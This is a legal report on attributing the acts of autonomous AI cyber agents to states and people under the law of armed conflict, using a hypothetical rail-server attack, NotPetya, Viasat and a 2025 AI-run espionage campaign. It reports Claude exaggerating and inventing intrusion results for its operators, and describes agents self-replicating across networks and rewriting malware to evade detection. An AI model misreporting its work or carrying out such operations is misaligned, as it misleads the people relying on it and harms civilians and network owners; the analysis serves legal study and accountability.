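# Attributing the Actions of Autonomous Software Agents under the Law of Armed Conflict

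## What are autonomous software agents, and what does the law of war ask about them?

An autonomous software agent is a computer program that pursues a goal through a network and chooses its own steps without a human approving each one. The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), governs how the parties to a war may fight. It places duties on states, armed groups and individual people, but not on software. When an agent does harm in a war, lawyers must therefore connect the harm to a state or a person and establish whether that state or person broke a rule.

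Agents complicate both jobs. The people who release an agent may not know which steps it took. Thousands of copies can work at once on networks that soldiers and civilians share, and anyone who obtains the software can run more. Governments have begun to adopt agents anyway, although the main treaties on the conduct of war date from 1949 and 1977.

### What counts as an autonomous agent

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can write code and operate other software. An agent's deployer is the person or body that sets its goal and limits and releases it. The agent examines the machine it is on, picks an action, checks the result and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a limit. Each running copy of an agent is an instance, and many instances may run the same model. Two instances with the same goal can still behave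 differently, because they meet different machines and because a model's output varies somewhat by chance. What one instance did is therefore weak evidence of what another did.

A fixed script also runs without supervision, but its programmers have decided its behaviour in advance. Stuxnet, the malware that interfered with centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009, acted only where it found a particular piece of Siemens software, and it had an expiry date of 24 June 2012. It was a script under the definition used here, because someone who read the code could work out what it would do on a given machine. Some lawyers nevertheless class it as autonomous, since nobody steered it after release. The behaviour of an agent built on a language model can't be reliably predicted by reading its code, so the deployer must rely on testing and on whatever limits the agent keeps to.

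With a remotely operated tool, a person at a keyboard chooses each step and the software carries it out. The same program can be a tool or an agent depending on how often it must wait for approval, so the boundary is a matter of degree. Kraprayoon and Ee report in *When AI runs the operations* that software did 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign that came to light in November 2025. They reserve the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could run a whole campaign alone at the level of the best state hackers. This report's definition also includes much less capable software. Knowing which decisions a person made, and when, is usually more useful to a lawyer than knowing how the software is classified.

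Physical autonomous weapons raise related problems but differ from software agents. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these weapons in its *Frequently asked questions* as systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. It lists the use of AI in cyber operations separately. Unlike a drone, which is in one place at a time and does its damage by force, a software agent may be on hundreds of machines at once, and will often do harm by stopping a service from working.

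The word "agent" also has an older meaning in the law of state responsibility, where it refers to a person or body through whom a state acts. A program is not an agent in this legal sense just because engineers call it one. The ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) uses the legal sense when it warns that states cannot escape responsibility by having their "organs or agents" pose as independent hacktivists.

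### What agents can do, and who is adopting them

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks to test whether advanced AI models can break into them. In April 2026 a model from the US company Anthropic became the first to get through one that imitated a small, weakly defended firm. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulation, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded without human help in every run they completed, whereas an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

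GPT-6.2 Astra made twelve attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions were favourable because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A military user could presumably obtain a model without safeguards, so that condition matters least for such a user. The lack of defenders matters more, since an enemy would probably have people watching its network in wartime.

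Google said on 16 November that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what its analysts believe is the first intrusion that AI ran from beginning to end with no human involved (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The account does not connect the operation with a war.

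Governments want these abilities for themselves. The US cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 commits the government to adopting and promoting agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Kraprayoon and Ee see that sentence as a sign of how far US policy has moved. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. Both readings can be right, since a strategy can keep an old framework and still add a new commitment to autonomous disruption.

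Among publicly known efforts, the US Army's has gone furthest. Its cyber command set up a task force in April 2026 to build agents for defensive roles. The agents train in an isolated test environment and then work inside the Army's own network, where human operators check their work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none had yet strayed, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

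That assurance concerns supervised agents on a network the Army owns. A second programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is for agents that would move through other people's networks and "neutralize" targets there, which could mean disabling them temporarily or for good. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that documents for contractors describe the programme as mainly offensive. According to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), public records call for software that works "with minimal human oversight". In one example from the Army's slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes copies of itself for them. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the Army chose one on 8 October. The slides planned a prototype for about 23 November, which looks ambitious because there was still no contract when Stanciuc wrote on 20 October. David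 Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous".

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of an autonomous agent carrying out an operation against an enemy in an armed conflict. But the ICRC told a UN meeting in July that states and non-state actors increasingly use cyber capabilities in current conflicts, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*. Some of those operations may have involved undisclosed agents. States rarely disclose how they conduct cyber operations, so the lack of a report is only modest evidence that no agent has been used this way.

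### When the law of armed conflict applies

IHL applies only once an armed conflict exists, with a few exceptions such as the duty to teach soldiers the rules. The threshold is low between states. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 cover declared wars and any other armed conflict between states that are parties to them, even if one side denies that there is a war. Fighting between a government and an armed group, or between armed groups, counts as an armed conflict once the violence is intense enough and the groups are organised enough, though fewer treaty rules then apply. Whether a purely digital operation could start an armed conflict by itself is unsettled, particularly if it causes no physical damage.

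An operation must also be connected to the conflict for IHL to apply. A gang that uses an agent to rob a bank during a war commits an ordinary crime, which IHL does not cover. Peacetime espionage by a state also falls under other rules, including those on sovereignty and the criminal law of the country it spies on.

The law on starting a war is separate, and its main source is the United Nations Charter. The Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, except in self-defence or with Security Council authority. States generally agree that this prohibition covers cyber operations whose effects are comparable to a physical weapon's. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* gives the example of making trains collide. Some states would also include operations that only stop infrastructure from working.

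Lawyers keep the two bodies of law apart because IHL binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A state defending itself lawfully can still commit a war crime with an agent, and an aggressor's civilians keep their full protection.

### Attribution, breach and guilt

"Attribution" has three meanings in this field. Technical attribution uses evidence to determine which machines, people or organisation carried out an operation. It does not always produce a name. Google's analysts inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but did not identify them further. Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named actor was responsible. Making that statement is a political choice, and a government may stay silent even when it is certain of the culprit. Legal attribution is a finding under international law that certain conduct counts as the conduct of a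 state. Investigators might identify the person who released an agent but still be unable to settle the legal question, because they do not know on whose behalf that person acted.

Legal attribution is one of two requirements for state responsibility. The standard formulation comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. If an army disables a purely military server in a lawful attack, the conduct is attributable to the state but breaches no obligation. If a private hacker wipes a hospital's records on a whim, those facts alone do not make it the act of any state. For people outside a state's own institutions, attribution depends largely on how closely the state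 controlled them, and international courts have used different tests of control.

The Articles contain no general requirement that the state meant to cause the result. Whether intention matters depends on the particular obligation. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make good the damage.

Individual criminal responsibility, by contrast, allows a court to imprison a person for a war crime, but only if it finds a guilty state of mind, which for most crimes before the International Criminal Court means intent and knowledge. The same incident can give rise to state responsibility, individual criminal responsibility, both or neither. The ICRC insists that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force, which excludes the program as a defendant. But there may be no human who meets the conditions for guilt. If an agent makes a choice nobody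 foresaw, a state could conceivably owe reparation even though no court could convict anyone.

### Three rules, and where they come from

The obligations most likely to matter are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states.

- Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
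- Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57) prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions (Article 57) oblige an attacker to do everything feasible to verify targets, to avoid or at least limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

A treaty binds the states that have joined it. More than 170 have joined AP I, but the United States has not. Customary law fills much of the gap. It consists of general practice that states follow because they accept it as law, and it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The core of all three rules is widely accepted as custom, although states disagree about details. The Articles on State Responsibility, which are not a treaty, carry weight because courts and governments treat much of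 their content as custom.

The *Tallinn Manual*, whose second edition appeared in 2017, ranks lower. In it, a group of experts convened by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia restates how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Lawyers often cite the manual, but it binds no state, and its experts disagreed on some important points.

The meaning of "attack" is the best-known of these. AP I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and the three rules above apply in full only to operations that meet this definition. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) reports that all the experts counted as attacks operations that the attacker should expect to injure people or damage objects, and that most also counted those that leave a system needing new physical parts. A minority would have included any operation that disables a system, even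 without physical damage. Several states have since gone further and treat data itself as an object that an attack can destroy.

Since a new treaty is unlikely for now, much of the law's development comes through published national positions like these. Their exact legal weight is unsettled, but according to the Lieber Institute, they at least help to interpret the treaties and are evidence of what states accept as customary law.

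### The rail example

A hypothetical case shows how these rules apply together. State A and State B are at war, and both have joined AP I. State B's army moves troops and ammunition by train, and a group of servers schedules those trains. The servers are in a commercial cloud, a data centre whose machines many customers share, including a civilian hospital that keeps its patient records there.

State A's cyber command wants to disable the scheduling servers. It acquires a commercial AI model, which a contractor adapts for the task. An officer sets the goal and the limits, and the command releases 2,000 instances. Each instance then chooses its own steps, without human approval for individual ones. Meanwhile, volunteers in other countries who sympathise with State A obtain the adapted software and run copies of it against State B from their own computers.

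During the night, the scheduling servers and the hospital's records system stop working. The cloud company's logs show many instances of one model, and at first nothing in them distinguishes State A's instances from the volunteers' copies.

These numbers are plausible. Thesis9 gives a cost of $50 for the quickest test run, so 2,000 runs would cost about $100,000, though runs against a real, defended network would surely cost more. Large populations of agents controlled by few people also already exist. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts controlled by about 17,000 people, an average of nearly ninety each.

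The case raises these questions:

- How can State B find out who released the instance that reached the hospital's records, when State A and the volunteers run the same software?
- Do the acts of all 2,000 instances count as acts of State A, including steps that the officer neither ordered nor foresaw? Do the acts of the volunteers' copies?
- What must State A do about copies it did not release, and what must the countries where the volunteers live do?
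- By what means could an instance tell a military server from a hospital's when both run on the same hardware? If it disables a server without damaging it, has State A carried out an attack at all?
- Should the officer weigh the expected civilian harm for each instance separately, or for the whole release?
- May State B's forces treat a volunteer as a target, and if so, only while she is at her keyboard or for as long as her copy keeps running?
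- Could a prosecutor convict the officer, the contractor's engineers or a volunteer of a war crime, if none of them chose the step that harmed the hospital?
- Would a verifiable label on each instance have shown who was answerable for it, and would a protective mark on the hospital's systems have kept the instances out?
- On which of these points have states said what they think the law is?

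## How do states work out who is behind a cyber operation?

Investigators usually start with the victim's machines. In the rail example, State B would first read the cloud company's logs and copy any software the intruders left behind. It would compare these with earlier operations and ask its intelligence services what they know about State A's cyber command. Ministers would then decide whether they were confident enough in the answer to announce it. Much of the evidence is traces that people leave by accident, and an agent that chooses its own steps leaves fewer of them.

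### From traces to a public accusation

Investigators begin by looking for code and infrastructure that match those used in earlier intrusions. Programmers reuse their work, and a group of hackers may rent servers from the same firms for years, so several matches together can tie a new intrusion to a known group. Security companies give these groups names, such as "Sandworm" for the hackers whom several governments identify as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

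A match between the code used in an operation and code linked to a known group or state is weak evidence if many people could have produced it. *MACI NotPetya* (Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, 2023) describes malware from 2017 that used a US National Security Agency tool leaked that April and another tool that anyone could download. An investigator who considered only where the code came from might have blamed the United States. Intruders can also fake a match. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated North Korean code, but US prosecutors later charged officers of Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

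Working habits are a second kind of evidence. Investigators note the hours the hackers work, the language of their code comments, their mistakes and their choice of victims. Working hours suggest only a time zone, and a careful group can fake them. The choice of victims is harder to fake, because a spy who steals unneeded documents to mislead investigators wastes much of the operation.

Governments can add evidence that private companies usually can't lawfully collect. Their intelligence services may intercept messages, recruit someone inside the suspected unit or break into its computers. This evidence can identify the organisation behind a group that investigators knew only from its earlier operations. Governments are least willing to reveal these sources, because the other side would then shut them off.

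Analysts then state how sure they are. In a list of Russian operations in the UK Foreign Office's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) "assess with high confidence that the GRU were almost certainly responsible". "Almost certainly" is a probability of about 95 percent or more on the scale British analysts use, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind that estimate. An analyst can give a high probability with low confidence, for example when there are only a few weak sources but all of them support the same conclusion.

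Ministers decide whether and when to attribute an operation publicly. They may wait until allies are ready to join, or hold back to protect a source or a negotiation.

### Why a government's machine is not proof of authorship

Suppose State B discovers that the instance in the hospital's records took its instructions from a server in State A's defence ministry. This is a valuable lead, but outsiders may have broken into that server and used it as a relay. A third state might have done so to get State A blamed, or an employee might have been using the server for a private crime.

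International experts have repeatedly cautioned against treating the origin of a cyber operation as proof of who is behind it. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 UN report in which government experts agreed that signs of origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may be insufficient on their own. The *Tallinn Manual*, quoted in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), goes a little further and calls a link to government infrastructure "usually insufficient evidence for attributing the operation to that State".

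Some writers would therefore reverse the burden of proof, so that the state whose machines launched the operation had to show its innocence. That state has the best access to the records, but Chen and colleagues, two Chinese and two European lawyers, agree that existing law contains no such rule. State B must find more evidence, such as intercepted orders, code that only State A's cyber command is known to use, or several independent traces that lead to the same unit.

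### How much proof, and who gets to see it

International courts have no single standard of proof. The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide, which is close to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. For lesser claims, a court may ask for clear and convincing evidence, which makes the claim highly probable, or for a preponderance of the evidence, which makes it more likely than not. Sometimes a court accepts indicative evidence unless the other side rebuts it.

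Few cyber disputes reach a court, so in practice it matters more how sure a state must be before it responds on its own. Chen and colleagues report a prevailing view that a more severe response requires stronger proof. On this view, State B could expel a diplomat on evidence that would not justify disabling a power station. Published national positions are vague about the exact level. The Czech Republic writes of "a sufficient degree of certainty" and Germany of "a sufficient level of confidence". Estonia asks for reasonable but not absolute certainty, and Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard of proof.

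The team's European lawyers think the law sets no evidential threshold for attribution outside a court, and that a state which acts on a wrong attribution is simply responsible for the consequences. Their Chinese colleagues think a state must meet some threshold before it acts, although they concede that it may be impossible to define. The disagreement matters most when a state guesses correctly on poor evidence. Such a state seems to escape responsibility under the European approach, but may not under the Chinese one.

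States have been more consistent about disclosure. According to Chen and colleagues, no state has published a position recognising a legal duty to release the evidence behind a public accusation. Russia has argued that governments should not blame a state publicly without supplying technical evidence, and the 2015 UN report recommended that states substantiate their accusations, but neither statement is binding. Germany sees disclosure as a way to make an accusation more credible.

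If State B obtained its evidence through espionage, it may have broken the law. The Chinese lawyers would in principle bar a state from basing a public attribution on unlawfully obtained evidence. The Europeans would let the state use the evidence but hold it separately responsible for obtaining it unlawfully. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it condemned a British minesweeping operation in Albanian waters but still relied on what the operation had found.

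### NotPetya and Viasat

NotPetya, the malware that Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp describe, appeared on 27 June 2017, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. Ukraine had by then been fighting Russian-backed forces in its east for three years. The malware reached its first victims through an update to Ukrainian tax software, then spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It displayed a ransom demand, but no known key could restore the data, and analysts concluded that its purpose was to destroy. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

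Security companies soon connected the NotPetya malware with the group behind earlier destructive attacks in Ukraine. The British government accused Russia more than seven months later, on 15 February 2018. The notes to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* separate two steps that public statements often combine. The NCSC assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The government then considered that assessment and "the broader context", and made a political judgement that the Kremlin was responsible.

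Britain published very little of its evidence. An NCSC announcement, reproduced in WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), mentions "several indicators" of a high level of planning, research and technical capability. Any competent state service would have those qualities, so the public had to trust that the NCSC had seen more specific evidence.

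Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp list nine governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Ukraine, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia. Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland issued statements of concern and support. The nine governments did not each investigate separately. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, said its government had relied on advice from Australian agencies and consultation with the United States and Britain. New Zealand's intelligence agency, GCSB, pointed to its partners' attribution in *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*. A long list of accusers is a better sign of diplomatic agreement than of how many governments examined the evidence.

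Hardly any of these governments made a legal case. Among the statements of condemnation, Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found direct references to international law only in Estonia's and, later, the European Union's. The most detailed public account of the evidence came from a criminal case. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced the indictment of six officers of Unit 74455. Malik and colleagues highlight the reuse of destructive code from earlier Sandworm operations and an overlap with the infrastructure of a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. They also count the use of Mimikatz, a password-stealing program, but this is weak evidence because the program is freely available. An indictment requires only probable cause, and no court has tried the officers.

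On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack on the US satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems on its KA-SAT network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. It also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found data-wiping software that resembled earlier malware US officials had linked to Russia, but they had only medium confidence in the resemblance. The timing and the military value of the target were probably equally strong evidence that Russia was responsible.

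The European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and others publicly attributed the attack to Russia on 10 May 2022. The NCSC again used the words "almost certain". The accusation took eleven weeks, much less time than with NotPetya, perhaps because the war had left few other plausible suspects. Official statements called the operation a "cyber attack", but Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, explains that the label was colloquial. When Stroppa wrote, no state had classed any cyber operation as an "armed attack", the threshold in the UN Charter for using force in self-defence.

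### The November 2025 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days the company traced an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The model's supplier made the attribution, rather than a victim or a government.

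Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that software did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before the model, Claude, broke into a system, used stolen passwords to go further, or took data out. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

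Anthropic's logs were good evidence of automation. They contained thousands of requests, several a second at the busiest times, which is too fast for a person. Far more data went into its model, Claude, than text came out, which suggested that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. This evidence does not show the group's nationality. Anthropic called the group Chinese and state-sponsored in its published account, but did not give its reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had "high confidence" in the conclusion.

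Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave reasons for linking the campaign to China in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence he could not disclose. The evidence he described is of traditional kinds, and the working hours were visible because people still had to start and approve the work.

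Critics wanted details they could check. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that good incident reports include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which let other organisations find out whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic published none. A security consultant quoted in The Stack complained that Anthropic's report lacked even an "attribution hint". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know how often people had intervened and which tasks AI had actually sped up. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs.

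Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of tool odd. A Chinese state group could have used a private model, and had every reason to expect a large US company to detect it. Saade suggested that the group wanted Washington to notice. That is speculation, and carelessness or convenience would also explain the choice. But doubt about the attribution is fair, because outsiders can't test it without the withheld evidence. Governments ask for similar trust, but a company that sells the model also has a commercial interest in how the public sees the model's power and safeguards.

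### What agents take away and what they add

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that sophistication, one of the classic clues, was no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. The way of working that Anthropic's investigators had seen in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker they investigated, from state services to lone individuals. An assessment such as the one Britain published on NotPetya, which stressed planning and technical capability, would prove much less today.

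Agents also weaken evidence from code. In the same study, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Investigators who link operations by similarities in their code will have less to compare if the code changes every few days. In this case, investigators still had other evidence. The group's targets and methods fitted Russian interests, and one operator was a Russian speaker who used a consistent nickname.

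AI models also make it easier to imitate another group. The Olympic deception took skilled programmers, whereas a current model can write comments in any major language and copy the published methods of a known group on request. The code comments in Google's November 2026 case are the kind of evidence that is easy to fake. In the rail example, State A's operation and the volunteers' could look alike without any imitation, because copies of one model would tend to make similar choices.

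Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that authorship becomes harder to trace when a few people have many agents acting for them. That is true of the individual steps, since no person chose them. But investigators may also have fewer people to find, and one operator's mistake may expose hundreds of agents at once.

The new evidence comes mainly from suppliers. When an attacker uses a commercial model over the internet, the supplier may hold the operator's instructions, the account details and a record of each request. It can also see several victims of the same campaign, while each victim sees only its own network. Agents' own notes are another source. In the 2025 campaign, Claude kept structured notes of the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each intrusion, so that another operator could take over. Investigators who seized such notes would have a fuller record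 than most human hackers leave.

Supplier logs have serious gaps. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other suppliers to avoid being watched. A military command would probably run its agents on its own computers, so State A itself would hold the logs. Attackers may also use someone else's account. Anthropic's 2026 study describes criminals who used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the supplier's records would at first have pointed to that victim.

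Investigators now use AI themselves, which creates another difficulty. Anthropic's team relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign, in which Claude had given the attackers invented results. Chen and colleagues think such tools leave the standard of proof unchanged, but that a court may need to look closely at whether anyone can explain and verify the tools' output. A state that wants its attribution to survive a challenge should keep the raw logs and have people check the important inferences.

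On balance these changes probably favour a well-resourced state that runs its own models. They are less helpful to volunteers and criminals who rent theirs from a company that keeps records and cooperates with the authorities.

### Proving the machine, the unit and the commander separately

Malik and colleagues set out a Tripartite Attribution Framework, which splits the proof into three findings that do not depend on one another:

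- Technical attribution requires forensic evidence that a system under a state's control carried out the operation. Several independent traces must agree, and none is enough by itself.
- Operational attribution requires a record of the unit or commander that configured and activated the system.
- Command attribution requires proof that the commander who authorised it knew, or should have known, what kinds of act it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

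They apply the framework to three past operations and reach these ratings on the public evidence:

| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

Malik and colleagues regard Stuxnet's US and Israeli origin as confirmed, but even after years of research, no public document shows who authorised it. Under their framework, investigators can know which states built a weapon and still be unable to make either of the other two findings.

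The NotPetya rating is more surprising, because the US indictment names a unit and six of its officers. Malik and colleagues still call the operational finding undocumented, since nobody has published the authorisation that allowed the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. A claim against Russia would not normally need that record, because under the Articles on State Responsibility it is generally enough that members of a state's armed forces acted in their official role, whoever signed the order. The record would matter more to a prosecutor, who has to show what a particular person decided.

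Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies have publicly attributed to the Chinese state, broke into US critical infrastructure. The intruders used tools already present on their victims' machines, so they left few distinctive traces, which explains the weak technical rating. The command finding is unresolvable because no public record sets out the chain of command for such operations in China. Malik and colleagues describe the campaign as AI-driven, which is doubtful because Microsoft's first report on it, in May 2023, described "hands-on-keyboard" activity, meaning people typing commands.

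Stuxnet and NotPetya were fixed scripts, and people seem to have operated Volt Typhoon, so the three cases don't test the framework on autonomous agents. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with Malik and colleagues' claim that legal attribution was eventually resolvable in two of the three cases, since no case passes the second or third test.

Separating the two questions is still useful, because State B might prove that the instance in the hospital's records came from State A's release and never learn what limits the officer had set. State A has the records that would answer the second question, and it has little reason to hand them over during a war. The framework would be more useful as a rule for deployers, who could record each release and the person who authorised it, than as a test that victims must meet without access to those records.

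### Defensive agents that strike back

A defensive agent needs to identify the attacker when it acts on someone else's computers, but not when it only blocks traffic or isolates an infected machine on its own network. Stroppa describes Mayhem, a prototype that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mayhem's designers meant it to stop intrusions as they happened, identify their source and exploit weaknesses in the attacker's system.

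Outside an armed conflict, a state that strikes back in this way usually needs a legal justification. One possible justification is that the response is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful act or repair the damage. The original unlawful act must be attributable to the state that the countermeasure targets. The response must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and the injured state must normally first call on the other state to comply. Stroppa doubts that a computer can make these judgements, especially about legal attribution.

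Stroppa's claim that human judgement cannot be encoded into a program, which is part of that argument, is weaker now that recent models handle ambiguous evidence much better than earlier defensive software did. The stronger point is that the evidence may not be on the network. It may come from an intercepted conversation or a source inside a ministry, and even a very capable agent can't weigh evidence it doesn't have. Governments took eleven weeks to announce who had attacked Viasat, but an agent that must strike back before the intruder leaves may have only seconds. It will have to rely on addresses, code and behaviour, which are the easiest things to fake. A third state could exploit this by staging an attack from another country's servers so that the defensive agent hits the wrong target.

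The state that deployed the agent bears the risk of such a mistake. If its agent takes countermeasures against a state that was not responsible for the original attack, the deploying state has itself broken international law, and it can't plead that the software made the choice. The law is less settled when a state uses force in the mistaken belief that it is defending itself. Some lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, and the *Tallinn Manual* judges the belief by the information available at the time. Even on this view, a government would have to show that it was reasonable to let an agent act on such limited evidence.

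Stroppa sees more room for retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as cutting off another state's access to a service that the injured state has no duty to provide. A wrong attribution would then cause a diplomatic quarrel, but the response would still be lawful. A state may also plead necessity without attributing the attack to another state, provided that its action is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. A software agent would struggle to establish that there was no other way.

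In the rail example, State B is already at war, so it does not have to justify disabling State A's military servers as a countermeasure, but it does have to know whose servers they are. If its defensive agent followed a volunteer's copy back to a computer in a neutral country and knocked out a local internet provider, State B would be responsible to that country for the damage.

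## When does an agent's act count as the act of a state?

Whether a state answers for an autonomous agent's acts depends on the state's relationship to the people who released or ran the agent. If State B can prove that State A's cyber command released the instance that reached the hospital's records, attribution is straightforward, because a military command is part of the state. Attribution is less direct and easier to dispute when a company or a group of sympathisers ran the software. The Articles on State Responsibility have a rule for each of these relationships.

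### Officials, soldiers and companies with public powers

Under Article 4 (International Law Commission, 2001), the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Organs include any person or body with that status under the state's own law. A general and a junior programmer in a cyber unit both qualify. A state can't escape the rule by withholding that status from a body, because the International Court of Justice also treats a body as an organ if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument.

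Article 5 covers companies and other outside bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison. The state is responsible only for what such a body does in that capacity. The *Tallinn Manual* gives the example of a company that the law authorises to carry out an offensive cyber operation against another state.

Under Article 7, a state is also responsible when an organ or an empowered body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it was acting in its official capacity. The standard example is the *Caire* arbitration of 1929. Members of Mexico's armed forces tried and failed to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who kept a boarding house in Mexico City. They later took him to their barracks, then killed him elsewhere. Mexico was responsible even if the men had defied orders, because they wore uniforms and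 used the barracks.

Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), suggests that servers known to belong to a state's operators can make software's actions look official, as a uniform does for a person's. Haataja imagines an official who secretly alters Stuxnet so that it also disrupts a competitor of the official's family business. The motive is private, but the operation would probably look official to the victim because it used the state's infrastructure.

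Article 91 of AP I may go further. It makes a party to a conflict "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, explains that some commentators read "all acts" to include what soldiers do as private individuals. They reason that soldiers at war are more likely than other officials to be in situations where nobody can tell whether they acted officially or privately. The Articles allow for this reading because, under Article 55, they give way to special rules. On this reading, State A would be responsible even for an operator who borrowed a few instances to act on a private grudge against the hospital.

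### Private actors under a state's control

States are not normally responsible for the conduct of private people. Article 8 makes an exception for people who, in carrying out the conduct, are in fact acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Instructions are the simplest case, but lawyers disagree about how specific they must be. The International Court of Justice has required instructions for each operation in which a violation occurred, rather than for a group's activities in general. James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the Articles, thought that open-ended instructions could also make a state responsible for acts incidental to the task. This matters for agents because their operators will usually receive open-ended instructions. A state that asks a company to disable the rail-scheduling servers specifies the result but not the steps, and the company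 leaves most of those to its software.

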